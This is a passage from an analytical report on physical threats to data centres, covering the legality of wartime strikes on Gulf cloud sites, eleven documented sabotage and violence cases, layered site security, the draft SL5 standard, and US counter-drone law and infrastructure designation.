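Even if a site passes the test, proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The attacker must also take precautions to limit that harm. Klaudia Klonowska and Michael Schmitt, in a Just Security article quoted by The Intercept, argue that if an attacker can limit a strike to the part of a data centre that holds military servers, it must do so. In practice an attacker will rarely know where those servers are. Castellanos-Jankiewicz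 says that even cloud providers often cannot tell what a given building supports.

It is also uncertain how to weigh the harm. The proportionality rule is about deaths, injuries and damage to civilian property, and its drafters were not thinking of a region losing its payment systems for several days. If payments fail, people may be unable to buy medicine, but a military planner would struggle to predict how many. UNIDIR raises the related and unsettled legal question of whether data itself can be a lawful target.

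Governments that put military work on commercial clouds also have a duty to take feasible precautions to protect civilians under their control. UNIDIR asks whether this could require separate buildings for military computing. Castellanos-Jankiewicz thinks that hosting military and civilian computing together could raise legal concerns if it makes a strike more likely or more harmful to civilians. Separation would make the civilian sites safer, but an enemy would also know which buildings to attack.

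The public record is not enough to determine whether the Gulf strikes were lawful. If the US military was using the sites, Iran could argue that they were military objectives, but it would still have to show that it had weighed the civilian harm. If the sites had only civilian customers, the strikes were unlawful, regardless of Amazon's other business with the Pentagon. Retaliation for attacks on Iranian civilian sites would not make the data centres military objectives. Russia made a similar claim of military use in September, saying that Ukrainian military intelligence had used one of the data centres it bombed. Such claims are very difficult for outsiders to check.

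The same reasoning could apply to AI data centres in the United States. The Intercept asks whether the Amazon site in Indiana that helped build Claude is now comparable to a bomb factory, given reports that the US military used Claude in its strikes on Iran. Kalpouzos answers that past use is not enough, but that the site could be targetable if it were currently training the model for military operations, for example by improving how it classifies objects.

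### A $20 billion site and a $5,000 drone

Commenting on the strikes, Joe Dominguez, chief executive of the American power company Constellation, asked who would insure a $20 billion site in the Gulf if it "can be taken out by a $5,000 drone", according to Axios' *Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era*. He was explaining why the Gulf may no longer be a good substitute for building in the United States, where his company sells electricity.

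The site is worth four million times the price of one such drone. An attacker could fire a thousand of them for $5 million, or 0.025 per cent of the site's value, so price is unlikely to deter a government that wants to attack, even if most of the drones miss. The exact figures hardly matter, because the ratio would still be 400,000 to one if each drone cost ten times as much.

It does not follow that a drone can be expected to do $20 billion of damage. Expected damage over a year depends on the chance of an attack, the number of drones that get through and the loss from each hit:

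*expected yearly damage = chance of an attack in a year × number of hits × average loss per hit*

Suppose, for illustration, that a site has a 5 per cent chance each year of being attacked with 100 drones. If one drone in ten hits the site and each hit destroys 1 per cent of its value, the attack does $2 billion of damage and the expected loss is $100 million a year. If defences stop all but one drone in a hundred, the expected loss falls to $10 million. The drones cost the attacker $500,000 in both cases. In a region at peace, the chance of an attack might be a thousand times lower, but the ratio of prices would be the same.

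Dominguez's phrase "taken out" also covers both the closure of a site and the destruction of its equipment. A single hit can close a whole site by starting a fire or interrupting the power, while ruining only a small share of the equipment. Computing hardware makes up roughly two-thirds of the cost of an AI site, so a strike that spares it leaves most of the investment intact. But the owner earns nothing while the site is closed, and its customers may lose data worth more to them than the building. The Gulf strikes closed sites without destroying most of their equipment. A few cheap drones can therefore close a cloud region for more than six months, which is alarming but doesn't justify writing off the full value of every site within range.

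### What happened to investment in the Gulf

Before the war, the Gulf was becoming the main centre for AI computing outside the United States and China. Kahn reports that President Trump's tour of the region in May 2025 produced more than $2 trillion in investment pledges of all kinds. They included Stargate UAE, a campus in Abu Dhabi that would be the largest AI facility outside the United States. Amazon had committed $5 billion to an AI hub in Saudi Arabia. Cheap energy, plentiful money and a good location attracted investors, and the region still had the energy and money after the strikes.

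After the strikes, the developer Pure Data Centre Group paused its investment in the region. Martin cites a September Reuters report that the UAE was revising its plans for Stargate, originally planned as a ten-square-mile campus, after the Iranian attacks. Iran had threatened that project by name. Martin also notes that insurance prices are rising, and argues that customers will want a promise that the disruption will not recur, which neither Amazon nor its competitors can give.

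The UAE is considering underground data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. In *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war*, Jones (2026) reports estimates from Larry Hall, who owns a bunker company in Kansas. Hall estimates that hardened underground construction costs more than $2,000 per square foot in the United States, about twice as much as building above ground, and takes over three years instead of one and a half to three. *Superintelligence Strategy* estimates a much longer delay, with underground construction taking three to five times as long as building above ground. However, Hall sells bunkers, and most of his clients want something smaller than an average data centre, so his figures may not apply to a campus the size of Stargate.

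Even if he is right about the building, the total cost would not double. Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that everything except the computing hardware makes up about a third of the cost, so doubling all of that would raise the total by about a third. The delay might be a bigger deterrent, because the chips lose value while the building is unfinished.

Murat Kantarcioglu, a computer scientist at Virginia Tech, told Jones that he recommends copying data to another region as the least expensive protection. Copies would have saved the files that AWS could not recover, but they do less for an AI developer, whose main loss would be the use of the chips. Physical protection, including drone defences, is therefore still being discussed for the largest sites.

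Despite the pauses and revisions, companies have not left the region en masse. AWS says it remains committed to its customers in Bahrain and the UAE and is replacing the damaged infrastructure. American companies were still building data centres in the region at the end of November, when Rezaei threatened to attack them.

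## Sabotage, plots and shootings outside war

Attacks on data centres are much rarer outside war, and their motives are harder to establish. Iran announced that it had attacked Amazon and gave its reasons, but police may never identify a saboteur or a gunman, and a group that claims an attack may list several grievances or take credit for somebody else's attack. Eleven cases since 2007 are well enough documented by police, prosecutors, established news outlets or specialist researchers to compare. Most have some connection with data centres or AI, and one is included because it is so often cited in discussions of power-supply security. Four cases involved data centres, three the power supply and four people. Only one is known to have ended in a conviction.

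### Attacks and plots against data centres

The earliest case has the weakest evidence. In March 2007 the Sunday Times reported that Scotland Yard had taken computer files from terrorism suspects and found in them signs of an al-Qaeda plan to bomb Telehouse, a London building where many internet companies kept equipment and exchanged traffic. There seems to have been no trial over the plan, so outsiders cannot judge whether it was ever more than an idea. The reported aim was to disrupt Britain's internet and was unrelated to local opposition.

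The only person convicted is Seth Pendley, a 28-year-old Texan who planned to blow up an Amazon data centre in Virginia. According to the US Justice Department, a member of the public alerted the FBI in January 2021 to his posts on a militia forum. The FBI arrested him that April, after an undercover agent gave him what he thought were explosives. He pleaded guilty in June, and a judge later sentenced him to ten years in prison.

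Pendley told the people he thought were helping him that the FBI, the CIA and other federal agencies used the servers, and that he hoped to bring down the "oligarchy" he thought ran the country. He also expected to knock out about 70 per cent of the internet. One bombing could not have come close to that, in part because Amazon spreads its work across separate availability zones and regions. He was willing to bomb a data centre to hurt the government, and had no complaint about the building's noise, water use or electricity demand.

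In November 2025, arsonists attacked a construction site at a data centre in Meudon, near Paris, in the first of these cases to involve a site meant for AI. The owner, Equinix, rents data-centre space to other companies and was building an AI campus there. *War Against Technology* (Lubrano, 2026), an analysis for the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism, attributes the fire to an anarchist cell. The cell accused Equinix of complicity in mass surveillance and genocide, and claimed that it works with companies that develop AI for border control and for weapons used in Gaza.

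The cell therefore seems to have chosen an AI data centre deliberately, because of who it thought the customers were. Lubrano's account of its statement mentions none of the complaints residents usually raise at planning meetings, and he describes no link to a local group. He doesn't mention any arrests either, so the evidence of motive is the attackers' own statement.

In mid-July 2026 activists from Extinction Rebellion in the Netherlands threw balloons filled with chemicals at a Microsoft data centre, according to The Soufan Center's *A Year of Monitoring* (2026). They objected to electricity use and to the undemocratic power of a small group of very rich people. The motive is easier to establish than in most of the other cases because the group campaigns publicly and gave its own reasons. Extinction Rebellion is an international climate movement, though, and there is no published evidence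 that people living near the site took part.

The Soufan Center, a research group that tracks political violence, presents the balloons as evidence of escalation, in the same paragraph as a plot to kill senior government officials. That makes the action sound more serious than the known facts support, since the group mentions no damage, injuries or charges. The action was sabotage if the chemicals ruined equipment, but probably non-violent lawbreaking if they damaged nothing.

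### Attacks on the power supply

In April 2013 somebody fired on a substation near San Jose, California, disabling 17 transformers and causing more than $15 million of damage. It is the best-known attack on an American substation, but has no established connection with data centres. The utility, Pacific Gas and Electric, avoided a major blackout by rerouting electricity. It had the substation working again in about four weeks because it didn't need to order new transformers, which now take an average of 128 weeks to arrive.

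The FBI said it had found no sign of terrorism, and an official at the Department of Homeland Security suggested in 2015 that an insider might have been responsible. Prosecutors have charged nobody. People who write about data-centre security often cite the case because the substation serves Silicon Valley. The attack is good evidence that substations are vulnerable and that a utility can recover, but it isn't evidence of a threat to data centres, because the culprit and motive are unknown.

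The January 2026 attack on power cables in Berlin, which cut off 45,000 homes and 2,000 businesses, has a stronger connection to data centres. Lubrano reports that the Vulkangruppe, an anarchist network, claimed responsibility and described the attack as resistance to the fossil-fuel industry and to AI's power-hungry data centres. He attributes to the network at least 13 attacks on technology infrastructure, including railways and power lines, since 2011. Its campaign therefore began more than a decade before the current rush to build AI data centres, which suggests that the network added them to grievances it already had.

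If the attackers mainly wanted to stop data centres, cutting public power cables was a poor way to do it, because data centres have their own generators and most households have no backup. Lubrano describes several European attacks that also harmed people other than their stated targets. In Grenoble in 2022, anarchists said they were targeting two electronics companies, but thousands of people and hundreds of businesses lost power. In 2025, arson at pylons near Berlin's Adlershof technology park left tens of thousands of households without electricity for days, and an attack on a substation and pylons during the Cannes Film Festival affected about 160,000 homes.

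The Vulkangruppe did much more damage to its intended target in 2024, when it attacked Tesla's factory at Grünheide, near Berlin. Production stopped for several days, and Tesla put the damage at several hundred million euros. The damage was probably greater because a car factory can't run its production lines on backup generators.

The most recent American case is harder to interpret than those in Berlin and Grünheide. On 21 June 2026 a device exploded at a substation in Mesa, Arizona. The utility Salt River Project owns the substation, which supplies a nearby data centre. Arizona Daily Independent's *Maricopa County Man Indicted For Explosion At Mesa Utility Substation* (2026) reports that Xander McLendon, 23, allegedly entered the fenced site and set off the explosion while trying to place the device on electrical equipment. McLendon was burned and called the emergency services. The explosion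 and fire caused nearly $148,000 of damage, about a hundredth of the damage in California.

FOX 10 Phoenix's *Man accused of causing explosion at Mesa SRP substation* (2026) reported on 24 November that a grand jury had since indicted McLendon on charges of arson, burglary, criminal damage and two counts of misconduct involving weapons. He is in custody on a $1 million bond, and his trial is due to begin on 10 March 2027.

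The man allegedly tried to blow up equipment that supplied a data centre, but neither outlet gives a motive or mentions any tie to a group that opposes data centres. The location is equally consistent with an attack on the electricity grid, since utility substations often serve many customers. None of the charges is for terrorism, so prosecutors may be able to win a conviction without establishing a motive.

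### Violence and threats against people

The strongest evidence of a violent attack over a particular data centre comes from Indianapolis. Shortly before 1 a.m. on 6 April 2026, somebody fired 13 rounds at the home of Ron Gibson, a member of the city-county council, while his eight-year-old son was in the house. Nobody was hurt. Gibson found a note on his doorstep that read "No Data Centers". City officials had approved rezoning for a data centre in the Martindale Brightwood neighbourhood the week before. Mirror Indy (2026) reports that Gibson had publicly supported it despite opposition from constituents.

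The note makes a data-centre motive very likely, but it does not show who fired the shots, whether that person lived in the neighbourhood or whether anyone else knew about the plan. Police called the shooting "an isolated, targeted incident" and had not identified a suspect at that point, according to CBS News. No arrest appears to have followed. Protect Martindale Brightwood, the residents' group formed to oppose the project, condemned the shooting the same day and said it would not let violence define its movement. There is no public evidence that any member was involved, though this remains uncertain while the gunman is unidentified.

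Four days later, a man threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. It set fire to an outside gate at about 4 a.m., according to OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026). Less than an hour later, the suspect, Daniel Moreno-Gama, allegedly went to OpenAI's headquarters about three miles away and threatened to burn it down. Nobody was hurt.

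The U.S. Attorney's Office alleges in *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026) that Moreno-Gama, then 20, travelled from Texas to kill Altman. Police found him with a document in which he allegedly admitted the attempt, argued against AI and urged others to kill the heads of AI companies and their investors. It listed names and addresses. He had also written about AI's danger to humanity and "our impending extinction". These accounts include no objection to data centres, and the targets were a house and an office. The case is relevant to the security of people who run AI companies, but it is a mistake to count it as part of a backlash against data centres.

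Moreno-Gama's lawyers dispute how serious the crime was and what caused it. Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026) quotes his public defender, Diamond Ward, calling the attack "a property crime at best". *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (Rodríguez, 2026) reports that by July Ward was saying Moreno-Gama had acute psychosis at the time. The FBI's acting head in San Francisco had described the attack as planned and targeted. Ward's claim of psychosis and the FBI's description could both be accurate, because someone with psychosis can still plan an attack and can act on fears that many other people hold without becoming violent.

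AP's *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty* reported that the defendant pleaded not guilty in May to state charges including attempted murder and attempted arson. He also faces federal charges of attempting to destroy property with explosives, which carries five to 20 years in prison, and of possessing an unregistered firearm. The US Attorney said his office would treat the attack as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed it was meant to change public policy or coerce officials. In July a judge set 19 August for the preliminary hearing, where the court considers whether the state has enough evidence for a trial.

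Jennifer Zink, the treasurer of Saline Township, Michigan, resigned at a board meeting in May 2026, saying "I can't take it anymore. The threats". *Data Center Backlash Turns to Threats and Violence as Anger Spreads* (2026), a Newsweek article in the Miami Herald, links the threats to a 1.4-gigawatt project that is part of OpenAI and Oracle's Stargate programme. The township board had voted against rezoning farmland for the project, but construction went ahead after a settlement.

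The article does not identify who made the threats or report any charges. Its one example, a wish that board members would die of Lyme disease, is cruel but isn't a plan to hurt anyone. Zink also described death threats, and police could find that some were more specific. Residents began efforts to recall board members, which is lawful, and it would be unfair to assume that the organisers had anything to do with the threats. Still, an elected official left her post, a more lasting effect on local government than any of the physical attacks is known to have had.

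The last of the four cases could have been the deadliest, but it has the weakest connection to data centres. In June 2026 the authorities stopped an alleged plot to use drones and guns to attack the crowd at a UFC mixed martial arts event on the White House lawn. The investigation began on 10 June, four days before the event, after the mother of a 19-year-old suspect told police that he had stockpiled weapons. Prosecutors charged five people with conspiracy to commit murder. The Secret Service said the event had never been at risk, although some suspects were still at large.

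According to prosecutors, the suspect had joined an online group with grievances about government corruption, the handling of the Jeffrey Epstein files and data centres "taking up all the water in communities". US support for Israel was another complaint. The alleged target was a sporting event attended by politicians, though Newsweek calls the case a sign of how quickly data centres have become a target for public anger. Data centres were one of at least four complaints, and no published evidence indicates whether removing it would have made any difference. Neither Newsweek nor the Soufan Center reports a link to a local campaign.

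These cases do not include every threat. *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats* (Gliha and Freeman, 2026) describes threats against local officials as a national problem. The Soufan Center collected posts about data centres, mostly from X and Reddit, between July 2025 and July 2026, and found hundreds that used threatening language, ranging from harassment to direct threats of violence. Threats against infrastructure were more common than threats against individuals, and only a small minority were aimed at council members, planning commissions or the companies involved.

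The Soufan Center describes these hundreds of posts as a small fraction of those opposing data centres. Many used words such as "fire" or "arson" about data centres in general, without naming a site or a person. Others were images of guillotines or bombs posted under an announcement, with no clear sign of intent. Some people used emojis or misspellings to avoid moderation, so the searches probably missed some real threats as well as picking up a lot of hyperbole. The number is better evidence of how people talk about data centres online than of how many attacks they are planning.

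### Motives that are easy to get wrong

A German case from September 2026 shows how little one can infer about motive from the choice of target. Over about a week, somebody tried to cause short circuits on high-voltage lines in three states. Several units at a power station near Cologne went offline for days, though no customers lost electricity. After the Berlin attack in January, people could reasonably have suspected another protest against AI's demand for power.

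Police arrested a 48-year-old man on 8 September and linked him to a series of letters claiming responsibility. *Germany* (Connor, 2026) reports that the writer attacked the grid as part of a campaign against fossil fuels and called generating electricity from them a crime. The interior minister, Alexander Dobrindt, described the attacks as apparent "climate terrorism" by a lone offender. No mention of data centres has been reported. The letters are better evidence than an ordinary claim of responsibility because, according to Dobrindt, they contained details that only the perpetrator could have known.

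Almost any attack on the grid could be described as an attack on a data centre's power supply, because data centres share the grid with other users. That description is accurate for Mesa, where the substation supplies a data centre, but it is misleading if readers take it to explain why the attack happened.

An unrelated incident can also be mistaken for an attack because it happens soon after a real one and close by. Two days after the Molotov attack on Altman's home, police investigated a possible gunshot nearby. Fox News reported that police arrested two people for negligent discharge of a firearm, and that OpenAI said the incident had no connection with Altman. A list of attacks compiled from that morning's headlines could easily have miscounted it as a second attempt on his life.

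Lubrano places the Gibson and Altman attacks within wider anti-technology violence that month. On 3 April, Italian police arrested a man in Rome who allegedly wanted to imitate Theodore Kaczynski, the American "Unabomber", who killed three people in a campaign against modern technology. On 7 April, anarchists used incendiary devices at the building site of a technology centre in Pisa and at electrical facilities that supply arms factories in central France. Lubrano warns against calling these events a coordinated campaign, but thinks that treating them as isolated would overlook how they converge on similar targets.

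That is a reasonable way to study hostility to technology in general, but it is much less useful for measuring the threat to data centres, because the suspects in those four or five episodes apparently had different grievances. The attackers in Pisa and central France denounced the link between technology and war, and Moreno-Gama feared that AI would cause human extinction. Only the note in Indianapolis was about a data centre.

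Some crimes at data centres have no political motive. In the early hours of 31 July 2026, thieves took copper wire from a data-centre construction site in Loudoun County, Virginia. Police stopped a rental truck the next day, found about $100,000 worth of wire and arrested three men, whom prosecutors charged with grand larceny. The telecoms company AT&T reported more than 10,000 copper thefts in 2025, with losses of about $82 million (Oladimeji, 2026, *Three Men Arrested For Stealing Copper Wire From Virginia Data Center*).

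The wire stolen in Virginia was worth about two-thirds as much as the damage to the Mesa substation. A site manager has good reason to worry about both and might record both as security incidents. But metal theft is common wherever there is valuable copper, and more thefts at data centres could simply mean that companies are building more data centres.

### What the eleven cases add up to

The table sorts the cases by what the attackers hit, planned to hit or threatened. None has a known tie to a local group that opposes a data centre.

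| What was hit or threatened | Case | Outcome | Evidence of motive | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre | Alleged plot against Telehouse, London, reported March 2007 | No attack | Suspects' files, as a newspaper described them | No trial known |
| Data centre | Pendley's plot against an Amazon site, Virginia, 2021 | FBI stopped it | His own statements about the federal government | Guilty plea, ten years in prison |
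| Data centre | Arson at an Equinix site, Meudon, November 2025 | Fire at a construction site | Published claim about surveillance and weapons | No trial known |
| Data centre | Balloons thrown at a Microsoft site, Netherlands, July 2026 | No damage reported | Activists' stated concerns about electricity and concentrated power | No charge known |
| Power supply | Shooting at a California substation, April 2013 | Over $15 million of damage, no major blackout | None established | Unsolved |
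| Power supply | Damage to Berlin power cables, January 2026 | 45,000 homes and 2,000 businesses cut off | Published claim about fossil fuels and data centres | No trial known |
| Power supply | Explosion at a Mesa substation, June 2026 | Nearly $148,000 of damage, accused burned | None published | Trial due 10 March 2027 |
| People | Shots at Ron Gibson's home, Indianapolis, 6 April 2026 | Nobody hurt | Note reading "No Data Centers" | No suspect publicly identified |
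| People | Attack on Sam Altman's home, San Francisco, 10 April 2026 | Gate set alight, nobody hurt | Document opposing AI and fear of extinction | Federal and state charges, not-guilty plea to the state charges |
| People | Threats in Saline Township, Michigan, reported May 2026 | Treasurer resigned | Treasurer's account and reported messages | No charge known |
| People | Alleged plot against a White House event, June 2026 | Authorities stopped it | Several grievances, including data centres' water use | Five people charged |

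Only Pendley's case has been proved in court to be about a data centre, and his motive was hostility to the federal government. No court has yet found that anyone in these cases acted out of opposition to data centres themselves. But a criminal conviction requires very strong proof, and it would be unreasonable to ignore the note at Gibson's home until someone is convicted. On the available evidence, opposition to data centres was probably the main motive in Indianapolis and Saline Township, and a large part of the motive at the Microsoft site. It was one of the stated grievances in Berlin and in the White House plot. In the remaining six cases, the motive was something else or is unknown.

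The outcomes were also much less severe than those in the Gulf. None of the eleven cases is known to have taken an operating data centre offline. In the five American cases since the start of 2025, the only reported physical injury was to the man accused of the Mesa explosion. The low number of injuries is partly luck, since 13 bullets hit or were fired towards a house with a child inside, and the White House plot could have killed many people. It therefore offers little reassurance about future attacks.

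Eight of the eleven cases happened between November 2025 and July 2026. Some of this apparently sharp rise may be real, especially in threats and violence against local officials, which have no parallel in the older cases. But journalists and researchers are now looking for such cases, and in 2013 few people would have connected a threat against a township treasurer with data-centre security. Companies were also building far fewer large sites then. Nobody can calculate how much the danger to each site or official has grown without a count of incidents that uses the same definition throughout and a count of the sites and officials at risk.

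According to Lubrano, there is no comprehensive database of anti-technology terrorism, and existing databases often file these attacks under broader headings, such as anarchist or right-wing violence. Some attacks are therefore probably missing from public view, and companies may not disclose minor sabotage or threats. Overcounting is also common, as when an article about a backlash against data centres includes an attack on an AI executive who was accused of endangering humanity.

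Court proceedings may correct some of these classifications. If evidence at McLendon's trial shows that he meant to cut power to the data centre, the Mesa case would become the first proven attempt in the United States to sabotage a data centre through its power supply. If the evidence shows that he acted over a dispute with the utility, or had no coherent motive, the case would belong with the other attacks on the grid.

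## How sites are protected and what the law allows

Operators protect their sites in layers because each measure works against only some attackers. No single measure would have stopped both the arson at Meudon and the drones in the Gulf. Bloomberg Government reported in April 2026 that data-centre owners largely decide what physical protection their sites need, and that the Trump administration had not indicated that it wanted new security requirements.

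### Protection in layers

The outermost layer is distance. A fence well away from the halls, with guards and cameras, gives staff time to notice an intruder and call the police. This works best against thieves, trespassers and lone attackers on foot. It doesn't stop drones from flying over, or protect equipment owned by others, such as the utility's substation in Mesa. It is also weaker during construction, when thousands of people have a legitimate reason to enter.

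Inside the fence, operators control who can enter each building and room. Kleyman (2026), writing for the data-centre association AFCOM, lists badges, entry logs, locked cages around equipment and mantraps among the usual measures. A mantrap is a small vestibule with two interlocking doors, which makes it hard to follow an authorised person inside. These measures keep strangers out, but an authorised employee or contractor can still do damage. More than half of the professionals in a 2026 AFCOM survey named human threats as the biggest security risk, but the question combined insiders with outsiders, so it is unclear which worried them more.

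Power and cooling need their own protection because an attacker who disables either can stop the chips without going near them. Some operators are building their own substations, which lets them control access, but the lines that feed those substations still cross other people's land. Fences also don't stop attacks through a computer network. An opinion article in CyberScoop warns that ventilation and door-access systems are often connected to the internet and poorly secured, and that interference with cooling matters more as AI sites adopt liquid cooling.

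Spare equipment can shorten the outage after an attack. It is most useful for transformers and switchgear, because new ones take a long time to arrive. FPRI's *Data Centers at Risk* (2025) points out that US military networks depend on the same commercial power and server supplies as industry, so a shortage of copper or transformer steel slows both. An operator that waits until after a major attack to order parts may be competing with the Pentagon for them. Spares are much less practical for computing hardware, because few operators can afford to keep a second set of chips in storage.

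Spreading work across distant sites is the only layer of protection that helps against every cause of damage, including missiles. It suits stored data and chatbots much better than large training runs. Harding wrote for CSIS after the Gulf strikes that data can be moved fairly easily but data centres cannot. Brian Levine, a former Justice Department prosecutor, told Bloomberg Government that a data centre can do very little to protect itself from a fighter jet's bomb. Defending against that kind of attack is a job for governments. Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare* predicts that new clusters of data centres will affect military planning, particularly in the Indo-Pacific.

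### What the SL5 standard asks of buildings

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is one of the most demanding proposals for AI sites. It is a voluntary standard, still in a preliminary draft dated March 2026. SL5 means Security Level 5, a term from a 2024 RAND report on protecting model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who steals the weights effectively has the model. Thiergart and colleagues belong to a non-profit task force that worked with security staff from AI companies, government and data-centre operators.

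The draft assumes that the attacker is a state operation comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. It concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, including building design, because companies can't add them quickly in an emergency. The task force wants AI developers to be ready by 2028 or 2029 to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to do so.

Under the draft, all equipment with network access to protected models or secrets must be in "Red Zones". The walls, floor and ceiling of a Red Zone must form a continuous barrier that muffles sound and blocks radio signals. Wireless devices are forbidden, and so are windows unless safety codes require them. Every entrance needs a mantrap, and sensors must cover the entrances and the space inside. Guards must respond to an alarm within five minutes if protected material is out in the open, or 15 if it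 is locked away. Only staff with the highest of five clearance levels may enter without an escort, and two authorised people must be present at all times.

Most of this comes from Intelligence Community Directive 705, which sets the US government's rules for keeping secrets inside the rooms where officials handle its most sensitive intelligence. Thiergart and colleagues think SL5 may need an updated version of the directive, with additions for AI data centres. The draft allows a company's own security chief to certify its buildings, and they list as an open question whether this gives meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation.

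Thiergart and colleagues say that the choice of rules from the directive depends on whether a developer is worried only about the theft of weights and encryption keys, or also about threats such as sabotage. Because a thief has to get the data out, the draft puts a physical limit on how fast data can leave the most sensitive area, which should work even if other defences fail. If a model's weights took up two terabytes and the limit were one megabit per second, for example, copying them out would take about six months, which leaves plenty of time to notice. The limit would not stop a saboteur, who doesn't need to take data out and may not even need to get inside.

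Some protections against theft make sabotage more damaging. The draft confines each enclave that holds model weights to one building and requires people to carry large transfers between enclaves on encrypted storage devices. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this might make it infeasible to train one model across several sites. A developer that follows the rule would have more of its work in one place, where an attack would do more damage. Similarly, if the encryption devices that link sites "fail closed", they cut the connection when they break, which protects the secrets but interrupts the work.

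The draft's objectives include availability, meaning that the system keeps running. But the draft does not settle how to separate the power, cooling and fire suppression that Red Zones share. Its list of attack routes includes insiders and physical intrusion but not attacks from the air. A site that met the standard would be very hard to rob and fairly hard to sabotage from inside, but a fire at a substation could still cut its power.

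### Who may disable a drone

Detecting a drone means noticing it, identifying it and tracking its path. This gives staff time to take shelter and call the police, but it doesn't stop the drone. Disabling the drone by jamming its radio link, taking over its controls or physically bringing it down can stop the attack, although jamming may disrupt other people's communications and a falling drone can hurt someone.

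US law treats the two differently. The main statute is section 124n of title 6 of the U.S. Code, *Protection of certain facilities and assets from unmanned aircraft*, which Congress extended to state and local police in December 2025 through the SAFER SKIES Act. As of December 2026, it gives these powers over a private site:

| Who | Detecting and tracking | Disabling |
|---|---|---|
| Site owner or private guards | No power under the statute to intercept a drone's control signals | No power under the statute |
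| State, local, tribal or territorial police | Yes, with federal training and certification | Yes, with a separate certificate and approved equipment |
| Departments of Homeland Security and Justice | Yes, at sites they assess as high-risk and that relate to certain federal missions | Yes, on the same condition |

An owner can still use cameras to watch for drones. Some detection systems, however, intercept the signals between a drone and its operator. The statute exempts the police from federal wiretapping law when they do this, but it does not exempt private owners.

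Police can act against a drone only if it poses a credible threat, and they must notify the federal government within 48 hours of disabling one. Their power covers threats to "people, facilities, and assets" as well as critical infrastructure, so it applies to a data centre whether or not the government lists data centres as critical. The power expires at the end of 2031.

A federal rule issued on 1 July 2026 created the two certificates. Officers must earn the certificate for disabling drones through an FBI training centre. The next day the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates radio, gave qualifying agencies permission to use approved equipment for 180 days, until around the end of December unless extended. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *CTIA Seeks Reconsideration of Four C-UAS Actions* (2026), the wireless industry group CTIA asked the FCC in August to add safeguards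 against interference with lawful communications. CTIA also argues that the FCC cannot exempt local police from the federal ban on jamming, because Congress chose not to exempt them.

A small drone can reach a data centre within minutes of being noticed, while the nearest certified officer may be an hour away. The *Critical Infrastructure Airspace Act*, a Senate bill from Tom Cotton, states that private owners of critical infrastructure lack clear legal authority to detect, track or disable drones on their own. According to CBS News, the bill would let some private operators do all three at designated facilities after federal training and certification. The House version, the *Critical Infrastructure Airspace Defense Act* (2026), went to three committees in June.

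The Justice Department must also report to Congress by 18 December 2026 on whether the police can fully protect critical infrastructure from drones. If they can't, it has to recommend how to extend the powers to owners. The best argument for doing so is that guards are already on site. But private employees could then jam radio signals or bring down aircraft near homes and roads, sometimes after mistaking a hobbyist or a news crew for an attacker.

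Governments are still working out how to balance these risks. In November, US agencies signed a memorandum on countering drones without compromising civilian safety. It followed a surge in unauthorised flights over sensitive sites, according to Vincent's *Agencies agree to counter unauthorized drones without compromising civilian safety* (2026). European governments are considering giving infrastructure companies more powers to bring down drones, partly because officials fear that drones could cut off electricity to millions of people, according to Defense News' *Europe weighs giving utilities, infrastructure companies more powers to bring down drones* (2026).

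### The House hearing and the official status of data centres

The US government sorts critical infrastructure into 16 sectors and gives each a lead federal agency, which is supposed to identify risks and help owners deal with them. Data centres do not have a sector of their own, but fall partly under information technology and partly under communications. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, leads on both. American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) argues that the lack of a dedicated sector leaves the industry outside the framework that triggers federal coordination, even though keeping AI data centres running is now of critical national importance. This slightly overstates the gap, given the coverage under the two existing sectors.

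On 29 April 2026, a House Homeland Security subcommittee discussed whether to change this. Its chairman, Andy Ogles, complained that the current arrangement leaves unclear which agency should understand the risks to data centres or lead the response to an attack. CyberScoop's *Congress, industry ponder government posture for protecting data centers* reports that three of the four witnesses favoured some change. Robert Mayer of the industry group USTelecom saw a benefit in a separate coordinating council for data centres. Samuel Visner, who chairs an information-sharing centre for the space industry, said it was "absolutely necessary" to regard data centres as critical infrastructure and protect them accordingly.

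The third was Mark Montgomery, a retired rear admiral at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank. MeriTalk's *Data Centers, Satellites Could Gain Critical Infrastructure Label* reported that he had pushed for designation, but in his written testimony he recommended a new sector only for space systems (Montgomery, 2026). For data centres, he asked Congress to make CISA explain where they fit in the existing sectors. At the hearing he went further and suggested a sector combining data centres with cloud providers.

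Scott Algeier, who directs the IT industry's information-sharing centre, IT-ISAC, took no position on whether data centres should be a separate sector. He told the subcommittee that they were already part of discussions about critical infrastructure and that IT-ISAC had set up a group for them. In IT-ISAC's *The Building Blocks of a Better CISA Partnership* (2026), he argues that the government should treat companies as equal partners and recognise the limits on what they can spend.

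In a November analysis for CSIS, *Data Is Physical; Its Security Must Be, Too*, Rajic (2026) urged policymakers to consider protecting the buildings themselves as data centres expand.

Britain designated data centres as critical national infrastructure in September 2024 and promised operators more government help in preparing for serious incidents and recovering from them. The designation mainly offered support, and in April 2026 Britain was still considering new cybersecurity requirements for the sites, according to Bloomberg Government.

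The European Union began by imposing legal duties. Its NIS2 Directive, adopted in 2022, requires companies that provide data-centre services to manage risks to the physical surroundings of their systems as well as to their networks, and to report significant incidents. Member states apply the directive through their own laws, so enforcement varies. An American designation would probably be closer to the British model, because designation does not by itself create security requirements.

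### Whether designation would help

Supporters of designation mainly want coordination. A single responsible agency could warn every operator about a threat seen at one site, plan with utilities and the police, and know whom to call after an attack. New America's *Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that most security work covered AI data centres only as part of wider efforts to protect data centres and critical infrastructure.

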